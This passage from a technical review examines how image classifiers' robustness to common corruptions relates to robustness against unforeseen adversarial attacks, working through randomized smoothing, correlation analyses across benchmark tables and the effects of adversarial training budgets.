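The distance from a clean image to its nearest error depends on the shape of the boundary. The boundary could, for example, be a sphere of radius 38.96 centred on the clean image. With $\sigma=0.1$, the noise vectors nearly all have lengths close to 38.80, and about 1% of the noisy copies fall outside the sphere. The error rate is still 1%, but the nearest error to the clean image is 38.96 away instead of 0.23. (Half of the noisy copies are still within about 0.16 of an error, as the theorem requires.) The error region can also have a thin spike that reaches almost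 to the clean image but takes up so little space that noise almost never hits it. A 1% error rate is therefore compatible with a nearest error at almost any distance up to about 39. The evidence for 0.23 comes from measurements of particular networks, not from the theorem.

Ford and colleagues themselves found an exception on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A network adversarially trained against small L-infinity perturbations was 78.2% accurate in strong Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. In pepper noise, it was 27.5% accurate, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. They attribute the lower accuracy to the network having learned to threshold its input, turning grey values into black or white. Thresholding removes small changes to pixels without making the network any better at handling noise.

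Many common corruptions aren't additive noise. Lowering the contrast pulls every pixel toward an average colour without any random draw, so the error rate for a single image is either 0% or 100% and the formula gives no distance. Robustness to noise doesn't have to carry over to such corruptions. Adversarial training had improved accuracy in noise, but on CIFAR-10 images with the strongest reduction in contrast, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate and the ordinary one 85.7%. With the strongest fog, the figures were 44.2% and 76.6%.

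Small differences between random distortions can matter too. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on noisy ImageNet images and tested it with the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory but only 10% accurate on the benchmark's saved JPEG files, which look almost identical, even though nobody had optimized the compression to cause errors. Average accuracy over random distortions describes only the distribution tested and may not hold when that distribution changes slightly.

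For attacks such as Snow and Wood, the same calculation could apply to the attack's settings instead of the pixels if the boundary is roughly flat in terms of those settings. Ford and colleagues measured distances only for changes to pixels, so their measurements don't establish this.

### When accuracy in noise gives a guarantee

There is one way to turn accuracy in noise into a proof of worst-case robustness, but it requires a different classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base network $f$ and let it vote on many noisy copies of an image. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label with the most votes:

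$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

If the winning label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, no perturbation with an L2 length below $R$ can change the label that $g$ returns:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

With two classes, this simplifies to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For $\sigma=0.1$ and $p_A=99\%$, the radius is 0.23, the same as the distance to the flat boundary above.

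Suppose an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change. Cohen and colleagues show that, among base networks that start with a share $p_A$ of votes for the correct label, the one that loses those votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. The correct label keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which gives the formula for $R$. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the real network's boundary. $R$ is also the largest radius that can be proved from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone, because any longer perturbation would fool some network with the same probabilities.

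The 2019 ImageNet results used ResNet-50 as the base network. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guarantee at a given radius.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy on clean images, % | L2 radius | Certified accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 0.5 | 49 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 1.0 | 37 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 2.0 | 19 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 3.0 | 12 |

More noise gives larger radii but lowers accuracy on clean images, which is about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The certificates also require a lot of computation, because the method has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. A radius of $4\sigma$ takes about 100,000 noisy copies, even if the base network labels every one correctly. Certifying a single ImageNet image took 110 seconds, and the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. Labelling an image without a certificate takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies,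 but the classifier abstains when the vote is too close, and an attacker may be able to force it to abstain.

The guarantee from randomized smoothing does not cover the base network when it labels an image on its own, as networks do on ImageNet-C. Smoothing needs a base network that is accurate under Gaussian noise, but that accuracy does not certify robustness without the vote over noisy copies of the image.

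The radii are also small next to a visible distortion. Lightening just 1,000 of an image's 150,528 colour values by half the range has an L2 length of about 16, so even a little snow is far outside the certificate. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes the guarantee to kinds of randomness other than Gaussian noise. But adding noise to an attacked image works well because the noise and the perturbation add up. Adding random snow to a picture with optimized snow isn't equivalent to changing the intensities of the attacker's flakes. The defender would also have to choose a type of randomness that suits the attack, which is hard when nobody has foreseen it.

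### Measures between the average and the worst case

Researchers have proposed scores that fall between average and worst-case accuracy. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, recommend a sliding scale, which averages a power of the loss over random distortions and then takes the corresponding root:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)^{q}\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

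If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this score equals $r(x)^{1/q}$. In the example with a 5% failing region, the score is 0.05 at $q=1$ (the ordinary average), 0.74 at $q=10$ and 0.97 at $q=100$. As $q$ grows, it approaches 1 for any image with a failing region of nonzero size. Other researchers replace the maximum with a smooth approximation.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that neither $q$ nor the corresponding parameter of the smooth approximation has a clear meaning in terms of robustness. They also point out that the sliding scale is hard to compute during training, while the smooth approximation has unstable gradients when it is close to the maximum. Their own measure sets a tolerance $\rho$ and counts an image as an error only if more than that share of distortions fools the classifier:

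$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\big(f(x+\delta)\neq y\big)>\rho\big\}\Big]$$

If a model fails on 5% of the possible distortions of an image, that image passes at a tolerance of 10% and fails at a tolerance of 1%. Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case training sacrifices too much ordinary accuracy to guard against a few rare distortions. On CIFAR-10 with a tolerance of 1%, their training method beat every alternative they tested by six percentage points.

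Tolerating a small share of failing distortions is sensible if the distortions are random, but it isn't much use against an attacker. In the comparison of searches by Kaufmann and colleagues, at least about 73% of the pairs have failing regions below 0.3% and so would pass with a tolerance of 1%, yet only 7.2% survive gradient search. A stricter tolerance helps only if one can still test whether an image meets it. To show with 95% confidence that an image passes at tolerance $\rho$, random testing needs about $3/\rho$ draws without an error, which is 3 million draws for a tolerance of one in a million. For distortions with many settings, any tolerance that one can check by random testing is therefore likely to give a score much closer to the average than to the worst case.

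Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, change the distortion budget instead. An Lp norm gives the same size to heavy noise that leaves a rose hip recognizable and to a change that turns it into something else. Their measure, Projected Displacement, depends on direction as well as length. A direction $u$ is unsafe if moving the image far enough along it changes the true label, and $g(x,u)$ is how far that is. The threat of a distortion $\delta$ is its largest displacement along any unsafe direction, relative to that distance:

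$$d_{\mathrm{PD}}(x,\delta)=\sup_{u\ \text{unsafe}}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

Nobody knows all the unsafe directions, so Muthukumar and colleagues use the directions from the image toward training images of other classes. In their rose hip example, Gaussian noise, motion blur and increased saturation have the same L-infinity size as a change toward another class, but a lower threat. The previous calculation explains the result for noise, since noise of length 39 typically moves the image only about 0.1 along any one direction.

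A budget of this kind can include heavy blur, noise and compression as well as small optimized perturbations, so one attack could search through many distortions that ImageNet-C tests only at random. The budget would probably rule out much of what the Mix attack in ImageNet-UA does, since Mix moves an image directly toward an image of another class. Accuracy within the budget would still be a worst case, in which one misclassified distortion is enough to fail an image, so a classifier could fail on almost every image while handling nearly all the permitted distortions correctly.

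## Do models that rank high on corruptions also rank high on unforeseen attacks?

Kaufmann and colleagues report scores on both corruptions and unforeseen attacks for six versions of ResNet-50. In this small group, the models that rank high on corruptions do not also rank high on unforeseen attacks. Four had no adversarial training. One is the ordinary network, and the other three trained on altered photographs. AugMix overlays several randomly altered copies of a picture, DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through another neural network, and Mixup blends two pictures and their labels. The other two models had adversarial training, one against L2 perturbations ($\varepsilon=5$) and one against L-infinity ($\varepsilon=8/255$). The table lists all six from best to worst on ImageNet-C.

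| Version of ResNet-50 | mCE (lower is better) | Accuracy on the eight attacks with random settings, % | UA2 (the same attacks, optimized), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| L-infinity training | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |
| L2 training | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |

The two adversarially trained networks have the worst mCE and by far the best UA2. DeepAugment has the best mCE and the second-worst UA2.

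### The correlations in the six-model table

A correlation coefficient $r$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. To calculate it for mCE and UA2, subtract each column's mean (74.5 for mCE, 6.1 for UA2) and multiply the two differences for each model:

| Version of ResNet-50 | mCE minus mean | UA2 minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment | −13.4 | −3.1 | 41.9 |
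| AugMix | −8.8 | −2.6 | 23.1 |
| Mixup | −5.3 | −1.3 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary | 2.2 | −4.5 | −10.1 |
| L-infinity training | 10.6 | 3.9 | 41.1 |
| L2 training | 14.5 | 7.8 | 112.9 |

The products add up to 215.9. The squared differences add up to 612.5 for mCE and 114.4 for UA2, so

$$r=\frac{215.9}{\sqrt{612.5\times 114.4}}\approx 0.82$$

Lower mCE and higher UA2 are better, so a positive correlation means that models that do better on one benchmark tend to do worse on the other. The same calculation for mCE and accuracy with random settings gives $-455.4/\sqrt{612.5\times 391.3}\approx-0.93$, so the results of those two tests agree closely.

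Accuracy with random settings and UA2 come from the same eight types of distortion, and yet their correlation across the six models is −0.86. So the disagreement between ImageNet-C and UA2 in this table can't come only from wood grain and kaleidoscopes being absent from ImageNet-C. The rankings turn over when an attacker chooses the settings. Kaufmann and colleagues draw the same conclusion in their main text, where they write that ImageNet-C performance correlates with the non-optimized versions of their attacks. (The caption of their table has "optimised attacks" instead. The numbers fit the main text, so the caption is presumably a slip.)

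Nearly all of the 0.82 correlation comes from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. The four networks without it have an average mCE of 68.2 and an average UA2 of 3.2, while the two with it average 87.1 and 12.0. This gap contributes 219.6 to the correlation's sum of products. Differences among the four networks without adversarial training contribute −11.3, and the difference between the two adversarially trained networks contributes 7.6.

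Among the four networks alone, the correlation between mCE and UA2 is −0.43, so the sign reverses. All three kinds of augmentation lower the ordinary network's mCE and raise its UA2 a little. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and it is common when a collection mixes groups that differ in both quantities.

### How little four or six models can establish

The −0.43 is nearly worthless as an estimate. Without the ordinary network, the correlation is +0.95, because among AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup, the network with the best mCE has the lowest UA2 and the one with the worst mCE has the highest. If Mixup is dropped instead, the correlation is −0.85.

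If the models were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from −0.98 to 0.90 for the group of four and from 0.01 to 0.98 for all six. But they share one architecture, and Kaufmann and colleagues chose them to illustrate particular training methods. Across all six models, the rank correlation between doing well on ImageNet-C and doing well under attack is −0.66. Random orderings of six models give a value at least that far from zero about one time in six.

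Adding just two more networks changes the result completely. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, report ImageNet-C results for many networks, including the base and large sizes of ConvNeXt, with mCEs of 46.8 and 44.6. Kaufmann and colleagues report UA2 scores of 9.7 and 10.6 for what appear to be the same two networks, since the clean accuracies in the two papers match exactly, at 83.8% and 84.3%. (The papers also agree on the ordinary ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7, which suggests that they calculate it in the same way.)

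| Models | mCE and UA2, without the two ConvNeXts | mCE and UA2, with them |
|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial training | −0.43 (4 models) | −0.93 (6 models) |
| All | +0.82 (6 models) | +0.08 (8 models) |

When the two ConvNeXts are included, the two benchmarks correlate strongly among networks without adversarial training, but the correlation across all networks nearly disappears. Neither ConvNeXt was trained specifically for robustness. Both are much better classifiers than a ResNet-50, so it is unclear how much any of these correlations reflects robustness.

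### What clean accuracy contributes

Models with better clean accuracy tend to have a lower mCE. They can also have a higher UA2, because a network that mislabels a clean photograph will usually mislabel the attacked version. Among models that differ widely in clean accuracy, the two benchmarks can therefore correlate strongly even if nothing else connects them.

Among networks without adversarial training, clean accuracy is strongly correlated with both mCE and UA2. Its correlation with mCE is −0.99 for the 13 normally trained convolutional networks that Liu and colleagues tested, from VGG-13 to ConvNeXt-large. Its correlation with UA2 is +0.90 for the six models without adversarial training in the main results of Kaufmann and colleagues. If clean accuracy were the only connection between mCE and UA2, their correlation would be the product of these two numbers, about −0.89, which is close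 to the −0.93 above. The comparison is rough because the collections of models differ, but it means that differences in clean accuracy can explain the −0.93 on their own.

Partial correlation is the standard way to remove the influence of a third quantity. Let $x$ be mCE, $y$ be UA2 and $z$ be clean accuracy. The partial correlation is the correlation between what remains of $x$ and what remains of $y$ after a straight line in $z$ has accounted for as much of each as it can:

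$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If $r_{xy}$ equals $r_{xz}r_{yz}$, the partial correlation is zero.

Among the six models in the table, the ordinary network has a clean accuracy of 76.1%, the L2-trained one 56.1% and the L-infinity-trained one 54.5%. Kaufmann and colleagues don't list clean accuracies for AugMix, DeepAugment or Mixup individually, but a network that combines DeepAugment and AugMix has 75.8%, so the three are probably close to the ordinary network. If all three have 76.1%, then $r_{xz}$ is −0.87 and $r_{yz}$ is −0.93. Their product is 0.81, close to the raw correlation of 0.82, so the partial correlation is 0.02.

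So the disagreement between the benchmarks also disappears when clean accuracy is held fixed. But with only six models this result is fragile, and an error of two or three points in the assumed accuracies could move it to about 0.2. The four networks without adversarial training all have clean accuracy near 76%, and the two with it are near 55%, so no calculation on these six can separate the effect of low clean accuracy from the other effects of adversarial training. And since adversarial training causes the drop in clean accuracy, holding clean accuracy fixed removes part of the effect of adversarial training.

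Clean accuracy and UA2 can rise together or move in opposite directions, depending on how the models differ. Better architectures raise both, but stronger adversarial training within a single architecture lowers clean accuracy and raises UA2. As the L2 budget in training goes from 0 to 5, ResNet-50's clean accuracy falls from 76.1% to 56.1% and its UA2 rises from 1.6 to 13.9. A mixed collection of models can therefore create or hide a correlation between corruption robustness and attack robustness, depending on how many models of each kind it has.

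### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, deal with the same problem differently. Where the relative version of the mCE simply subtracts each model's clean error, they fit a baseline $\beta$ to models with no special training for robustness, so that $\beta(a)$ is the accuracy on altered images that one would expect from a model with ordinary accuracy $a$. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that:

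$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{altered}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

Relative robustness accompanies effective robustness as a second measure. It is the change in accuracy on altered images when a developer applies a robustness method to a given model. A method can have positive effective robustness and negative relative robustness if it lowers accuracy on both unaltered and altered images, but the drop on altered images is smaller than expected.

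Adversarial training seems to do this on ImageNet-C. The table matches adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of about the same clean accuracy. The L2-trained ResNet-50 is from the six-model table. The other adversarially trained networks are from Liu and colleagues, who trained them against L-infinity perturbations of 4/255.

| Ordinary network | Clean accuracy, % | mCE | Adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy, % | mCE |
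|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 100 | ResNet-50 (L2) | 56.1 | 89.0 |
| VGG-19 | 72.2 | 88.9 | ResNet-152 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 76.7 | ConvNeXt-small | 76.1 | 63.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.3 | 70.4 | ConvNeXt-base | 77.1 | 61.2 |

In every row, the adversarially trained network has the lower mCE, by 9 to 13 points. Its architecture is also always newer or deeper, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference. Still, an mCE of 89.0 is good for a network that classifies only 56% of clean images correctly.

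The results for random settings in the six-model table show the same pattern. With random distortions, the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy drops 20.9 percentage points from its clean level, compared with 12.9 points for the L2-trained network and 13.9 for the L-infinity-trained one. The adversarially trained networks lose less, but their clean accuracy is so much lower that they still end up less accurate than the ordinary network.

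Relative robustness leads to the opposite conclusion. Liu and colleagues tested nine ResNet, ConvNeXt and ViT networks trained on ImageNet with and without adversarial training. In eight of the nine, mCE is higher with adversarial training. For ResNet-50, for example, it rises from 76.7 to 84.7. The exception is ViT-base, where it falls from 65.7 to 63.4. Raw mCE is the relevant measure for ranking models by their scores, and adversarial training usually lowers a network's rank on it, for reasons the next section explains.

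### OODRobustBench

Other studies cover many more models, but most correlate something slightly different. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 706 models built to withstand attacks, most of them for CIFAR-10, in *OODRobustBench*. They took 187 from other researchers' published work and trained the rest themselves. Their shifted images combine the 15 common corruptions with four sets of differently collected pictures, and the two groups are weighted equally.

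Li and colleagues also ran six attacks that most of the models had not trained on. Two are Lp attacks, one with a larger budget than in training and one with a different norm. PPGD and LPA limit the estimated difference a person would see between the original and altered images. ReColor changes an image's colours, and StAdv, which Kaufmann and colleagues adapted into Elastic, warps the image. Li and colleagues left out snow, wood grain and the rest of ImageNet-UA because they lacked the computing resources to include them.

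For 20 models trained against L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, they list both accuracy on shifted images and average accuracy under the six attacks. The correlation between the two is +0.56, so models that do better on one tend to do better on the other. Without one model, the correlation is +0.86. That model, trained with a method called hypersphere embedding, has below-average accuracy on shifted images (66.9%) but the second-best accuracy under unforeseen attacks (46.2%).

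Clean accuracy accounts for much of this correlation. Across the 20 models, accuracy on clean images and accuracy on shifted images correlate at 0.995, so the shifted images add little information beyond clean accuracy. With clean accuracy held fixed, the partial correlation is 0.40, or 0.45 without the hypersphere model.

The 20 models also aren't typical of the collection. They are the ten most robust on the leaderboard plus ten from further down, and the best models tend to be best at everything. Among these 20, accuracy under the L-infinity attack used in training correlates with accuracy on shifted images at +0.88, but Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between the two across their full set of CIFAR-10 models. The choice of models may have inflated the +0.56 in the same way.

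A second list in the same study covers 16 defences of very different kinds. Across these defences, the correlation between accuracy on shifted images and average accuracy under the six attacks is −0.79. CARD-Deck and PLAT, two leading methods from a public ranking for common corruptions, have the highest accuracy on shifted images (83.5% and 80.3%) but 0.0% accuracy against the six attacks. A network trained against perceptual attacks with an added regularization term has the highest accuracy under attack, at 47.8%, and 56.8% accuracy on shifted images. Without CARD-Deck and PLAT, the correlation is still −0.60.

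This second list is an imperfect test because several of the defences were trained on ReColor, StAdv or perceptual attacks, so some of the six attacks were not unforeseen for them. But the two lists together show the same pattern as the ResNet-50 table. Rankings on the two tests are similar when the models differ mainly in how well someone applied the same method, but not when the methods themselves differ.

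Li and colleagues also checked how well clean accuracy predicts accuracy on each corruption, using $R^2$, the share of the variation between models that a straight line explains. For Gaussian and shot noise on CIFAR-10, $R^2$ is close to 0 for ordinary models and about 0.8 for adversarially trained ones. The figures for ordinary models come from an earlier study that transformed the accuracies to make them fit a line better, so the real difference may be even larger. Li and colleagues argue that noise damages ordinary models by widely varying amounts, while adversarial training reduces the damage and so leaves less room for models to differ. Accuracy on noise therefore reflects robustness more in ordinary models than in adversarially trained ones, where it depends more on how well the model classifies clean images.

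### Collections that measure only Lp attacks

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, including 38 corruptions and PGD attacks with small L-infinity and L2 budgets. Their public data therefore include both corruption and attack results for a large and varied set of models. Two correlations from the study, however, compare artificial distortions with new photographs, not corruptions with attacks. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, has a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with the drop in accuracy under PGD.

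One can't combine them into a correlation between corruptions and attacks. If $x$ and $y$ correlate with $z$ at 0.24 and −0.05, then $r_{xy}$ can lie anywhere in the range

$$r_{xz}r_{yz}\pm\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}$$

which runs from −0.98 to +0.96. So the two published numbers are compatible with almost perfect agreement between corruptions and attacks and with almost perfect disagreement.

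The study's video tests are more relevant. Taori and colleagues used short stretches of video in which neighbouring frames look nearly the same to people, and scored each model on the worst frame in a 20-frame neighbourhood. This is like a mild, natural attack because the hardest frame depends on the model, but there are only about 20 candidates and nobody optimizes anything. Most methods for improving robustness, including those that help on corruptions, gave no effective robustness on this test. Networks adversarially trained against Lp attacks were one of the exceptions, averaging 6.7 points of effective robustness on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. They still labelled fewer of the worst frames correctly than the ordinary networks they were based on, by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points. As on ImageNet-C, they started with low accuracy and lost less of it than expected.

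Liu and colleagues tested 55 ImageNet models on corruptions, several other kinds of altered images and a range of attacks. They conclude that, for a given architecture, robustness to attacks trades off against robustness to natural changes in the images. All of their attacks are Lp attacks, so this trade-off isn't directly between corruptions and unforeseen attacks. It also applies within an architecture, so a model could still beat one with a different architecture on both benchmarks. Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base has an mCE of 61.2, well below the ordinary ResNet-50's 76.7. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a ConvNeXt-base trained against the same attack with the same budget and found a UA2 of 22.3, compared with 1.6 for the ordinary ResNet-50. The two ConvNeXts aren't the same network, as their clean accuracies differ by a point, but either one would probably beat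 the ordinary ResNet-50 on both benchmarks.

Rankings can also change with the size of the distortion. Liu and colleagues cite one earlier study that found transformers more robust to attacks than convolutional networks and another that found no advantage. They attribute the conflict to different distortion budgets, so they plot accuracy against the budget instead of reporting a single number.

Model rankings also change when there is no attacker. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce pictures with gradually increasing amounts of 14 changes in weather and style, such as snow. They tested more than 40 classifiers and found that the models' ranking depends on the type and strength of the change. If two average-case tests can rank the same models differently, a corruption benchmark is unlikely to match the ranking under attack exactly, even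 where the two broadly agree.

Dünkel and colleagues also record each image's failure point, the smallest amount of a change at which the classifier gets the label wrong. This worst-case search varies one setting and holds the rest of the image fixed, so it is much closer to ImageNet-C's severity levels than to the snow attack.

### Whether Lp robustness is a better predictor

If corruptions predict unforeseen attacks poorly, accuracy under ordinary Lp attacks might predict them better, since those at least involve an attacker. Kaufmann and colleagues state that Lp robustness correlates with UA2 among adversarially trained models. As a rough check, across the four adversarially trained models in their main results, accuracy under an L-infinity attack (4/255) correlates with UA2 at +0.90. Clean accuracy correlates slightly more strongly, at +0.97, because two of the four are modern networks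 that outperform the two ResNet-50s on every measure.

Among models without adversarial training, Lp robustness does not help predict UA2. Four of them have 0.0% accuracy under the L-infinity attack, yet their UA2 ranges from 1.6 for ResNet-50 to 19.2 for ConvNeXt-V2-large. Across all ten models, the correlation is +0.44, but it falls to +0.33 when DINOv2's 15.3% accuracy under PGD is replaced with the 0.0% found by stronger searches.

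Ranking models by Lp robustness can also give the wrong order for unforeseen attacks. The L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 scores higher than the L2-trained one under the L-infinity attack (38.9% against 34.1%) but lower on UA2 (10.0 against 13.9). Its lead under the L-infinity attack isn't surprising, because it was trained on that attack.

In Li and colleagues' larger collection, the answer depends on the unforeseen attack. Robustness to the Lp attack used in training predicts robustness to other Lp attacks well, with $R^2$ above 0.7 in every setting they tested. It also predicts robustness to ReColor well. For models trained against L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, it barely predicts robustness to StAdv, which warps images, or to LPA, with $R^2$ close to 0 for both.

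They also extended the fitted lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness to the Lp attack it was trained on. With L-infinity training, such a model would average only 52% accuracy against the six unforeseen attacks, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With L2 training on CIFAR-10, it would average only 35%. The best CIFAR-10 model they list has 70.7% accuracy under the L-infinity attack, so the line extends well past any real model, and for attacks such as StAdv it barely fits the existing models.

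## Does adversarial training improve both kinds of robustness?

Adversarial training against Lp attacks usually improves robustness to unforeseen attacks, but the gains stop or reverse when the perturbation budget is too large. It improves robustness to common corruptions only when the budget is very small, and on ImageNet even a carefully chosen budget has hardly helped.

### Unforeseen attacks

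For the earlier version of the benchmark, Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100 with a range of attack budgets. For each training image, they picked a random wrong class, drew an attack size between zero and the budget, and ran a 10-step attack toward that class. They trained each network only on the attacked images. The budgets below use the 0 to 255 colour scale.

| L-infinity budget | Clean accuracy, % | mUAR | L2 budget | Clean accuracy, % | mUAR |
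|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.7 | 14.0 | none | 86.7 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 30.7 | 150 | 86.6 | 27.1 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 36.9 | 300 | 85.9 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 42.3 | 600 | 84.7 | 40.0 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 42.2 | 1,200 | 82.3 | 46.8 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 37.5 | 2,400 | 76.8 | 50.7 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 31.8 | 4,800 | 68.3 | 50.5 |

With L-infinity training, the mUAR peaks at a budget of 4 and then falls by about ten points. A developer who tested only against L-infinity attacks would miss this drop, because the UAR against those attacks rises from 72.1 at a budget of 4 to 89.1 at 16. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network fits L-infinity distortions and does worse on everything else as a result. L2 training reaches a higher peak mUAR, 50.7, but at that budget it lowers clean accuracy by about ten points.

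Adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 1 already more than doubles the mUAR and lowers clean accuracy by only half a point.

An mUAR of 50.7 is still far below the UARs from training on the test attack itself, which are above 80 for every attack. Kang and colleagues tried to close the gap by training against L-infinity and L2 attacks together, using whichever attacked image had the higher loss. This doubled the computation and raised the best mUAR from 50.7 to 50.9. Combining L-infinity with L1 or with Elastic worked worse than training on L1 or Elastic alone.

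In the 2023 version, adversarial training raises a ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6 to 13.9 (L2) or 10.0 (L-infinity), at a cost of at least 20 points of clean accuracy. The results of Kaufmann and colleagues for each attack show where the gains come from:

| ResNet-50 accuracy, % | Ordinary | L2, 5 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0 | 39.7 | 6.9 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 19.4 | 23.9 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
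| Glitch | 0.4 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.9 | 11.8 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

On UA2, L2 training's whole advantage over L-infinity training comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L2-trained network averages 10.2% and the L-infinity-trained one 10.4%. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline. The earlier version supports that recommendation, but UA2 does so only because it includes JPEG. A ConvNeXt-base trained with half the L-infinity budget reaches 39.0% against JPEG, so the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 may be weak against it simply because its budget is too large.

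As in the earlier version, larger L2 budgets bring diminishing returns. A budget of 1 gives a UA2 of 6.4, a budget of 3 gives 12.2 and a budget of 5 gives 13.9. Each of these steps lowers clean accuracy by between six and seven points, and the last one adds only 1.7 points of UA2. Small budgets also give a much worse trade-off between UA2 and clean accuracy here than on ImageNet-100. That may be because there are ten times as many classes here, or because Kang and colleagues train on milder attacks, with a random size and a fixed wrong class.

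### Three studies of corruptions

Early studies of adversarial training and common corruptions came to three different conclusions.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) conclude in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that the two are independent. They trained ResNet-18s to sort ImageNet photographs into five broad classes, such as dogs and insects, and tested them on ten perturbations. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on perturbed images by its accuracy on clean ones. The ordinary network averaged 0.85, and four adversarially trained networks averaged between 0.84 and 0.85.

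That average hides large changes in both directions. With PGD training, the score rose from 0.81 to 0.95 on Gaussian noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 on blur, but fell from 0.87 to 0.75 on contrast and from 0.94 to 0.87 on brightness. The changes happen to cancel out, which isn't the same as independence. Laugros and colleagues deliberately included only one kind of noise and one kind of blur, whereas ImageNet-C has three and four. If noise counted three times and blur four times in their average, the ordinary network would score 0.83 and the PGD-trained one 0.88, and the study would presumably have had a different title. (Dividing by clean accuracy also hides any loss of clean accuracy, so the share of perturbed images that the network labels correctly may have fallen anyway.)

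Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on corrupted images. They used ImageNet-C to test networks that other researchers had trained against L-infinity attacks. Average accuracy was 29.1% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary one. For ResNet-152, a deeper network, it was 35.0% compared with 45.0%. An AlexNet trained against universal attacks, in which the attacker must find one distortion for all images, did slightly better than an ordinary AlexNet, with 22.2% accuracy compared with 21.1%.

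Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, argue that such studies used unsuitable budgets because they tested public networks built to withstand attacks. Kireev and colleagues instead trained ResNet-18s at many budgets and kept the one with the best corruption accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, an ordinary network averages 74.6% accuracy. The best L-infinity budget, 1/255, raises that to 82.7%, and the best L2 budget, 0.1, to 83.4%. Clean accuracy falls by less than two points in both cases.

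On the corrupted version of ImageNet-100, adversarial training with a tuned budget raises accuracy only slightly. L-infinity training raises it from 47.5% to 47.7%, a difference that could easily be chance, and L2 training raises it to 48.4%. Choosing the budget by its results on the test corruptions could slightly inflate these accuracies, but Kireev and colleagues got the same accuracies when they chose it using the four extra corruptions.

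### How much the budget explains

On CIFAR-10, changing only the perturbation budget used in training can turn a large gain in accuracy into a loss. The accuracies below are for Kireev and colleagues' L2-trained networks, with budgets measured on colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

| CIFAR-10-C accuracy, % | No training attack | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
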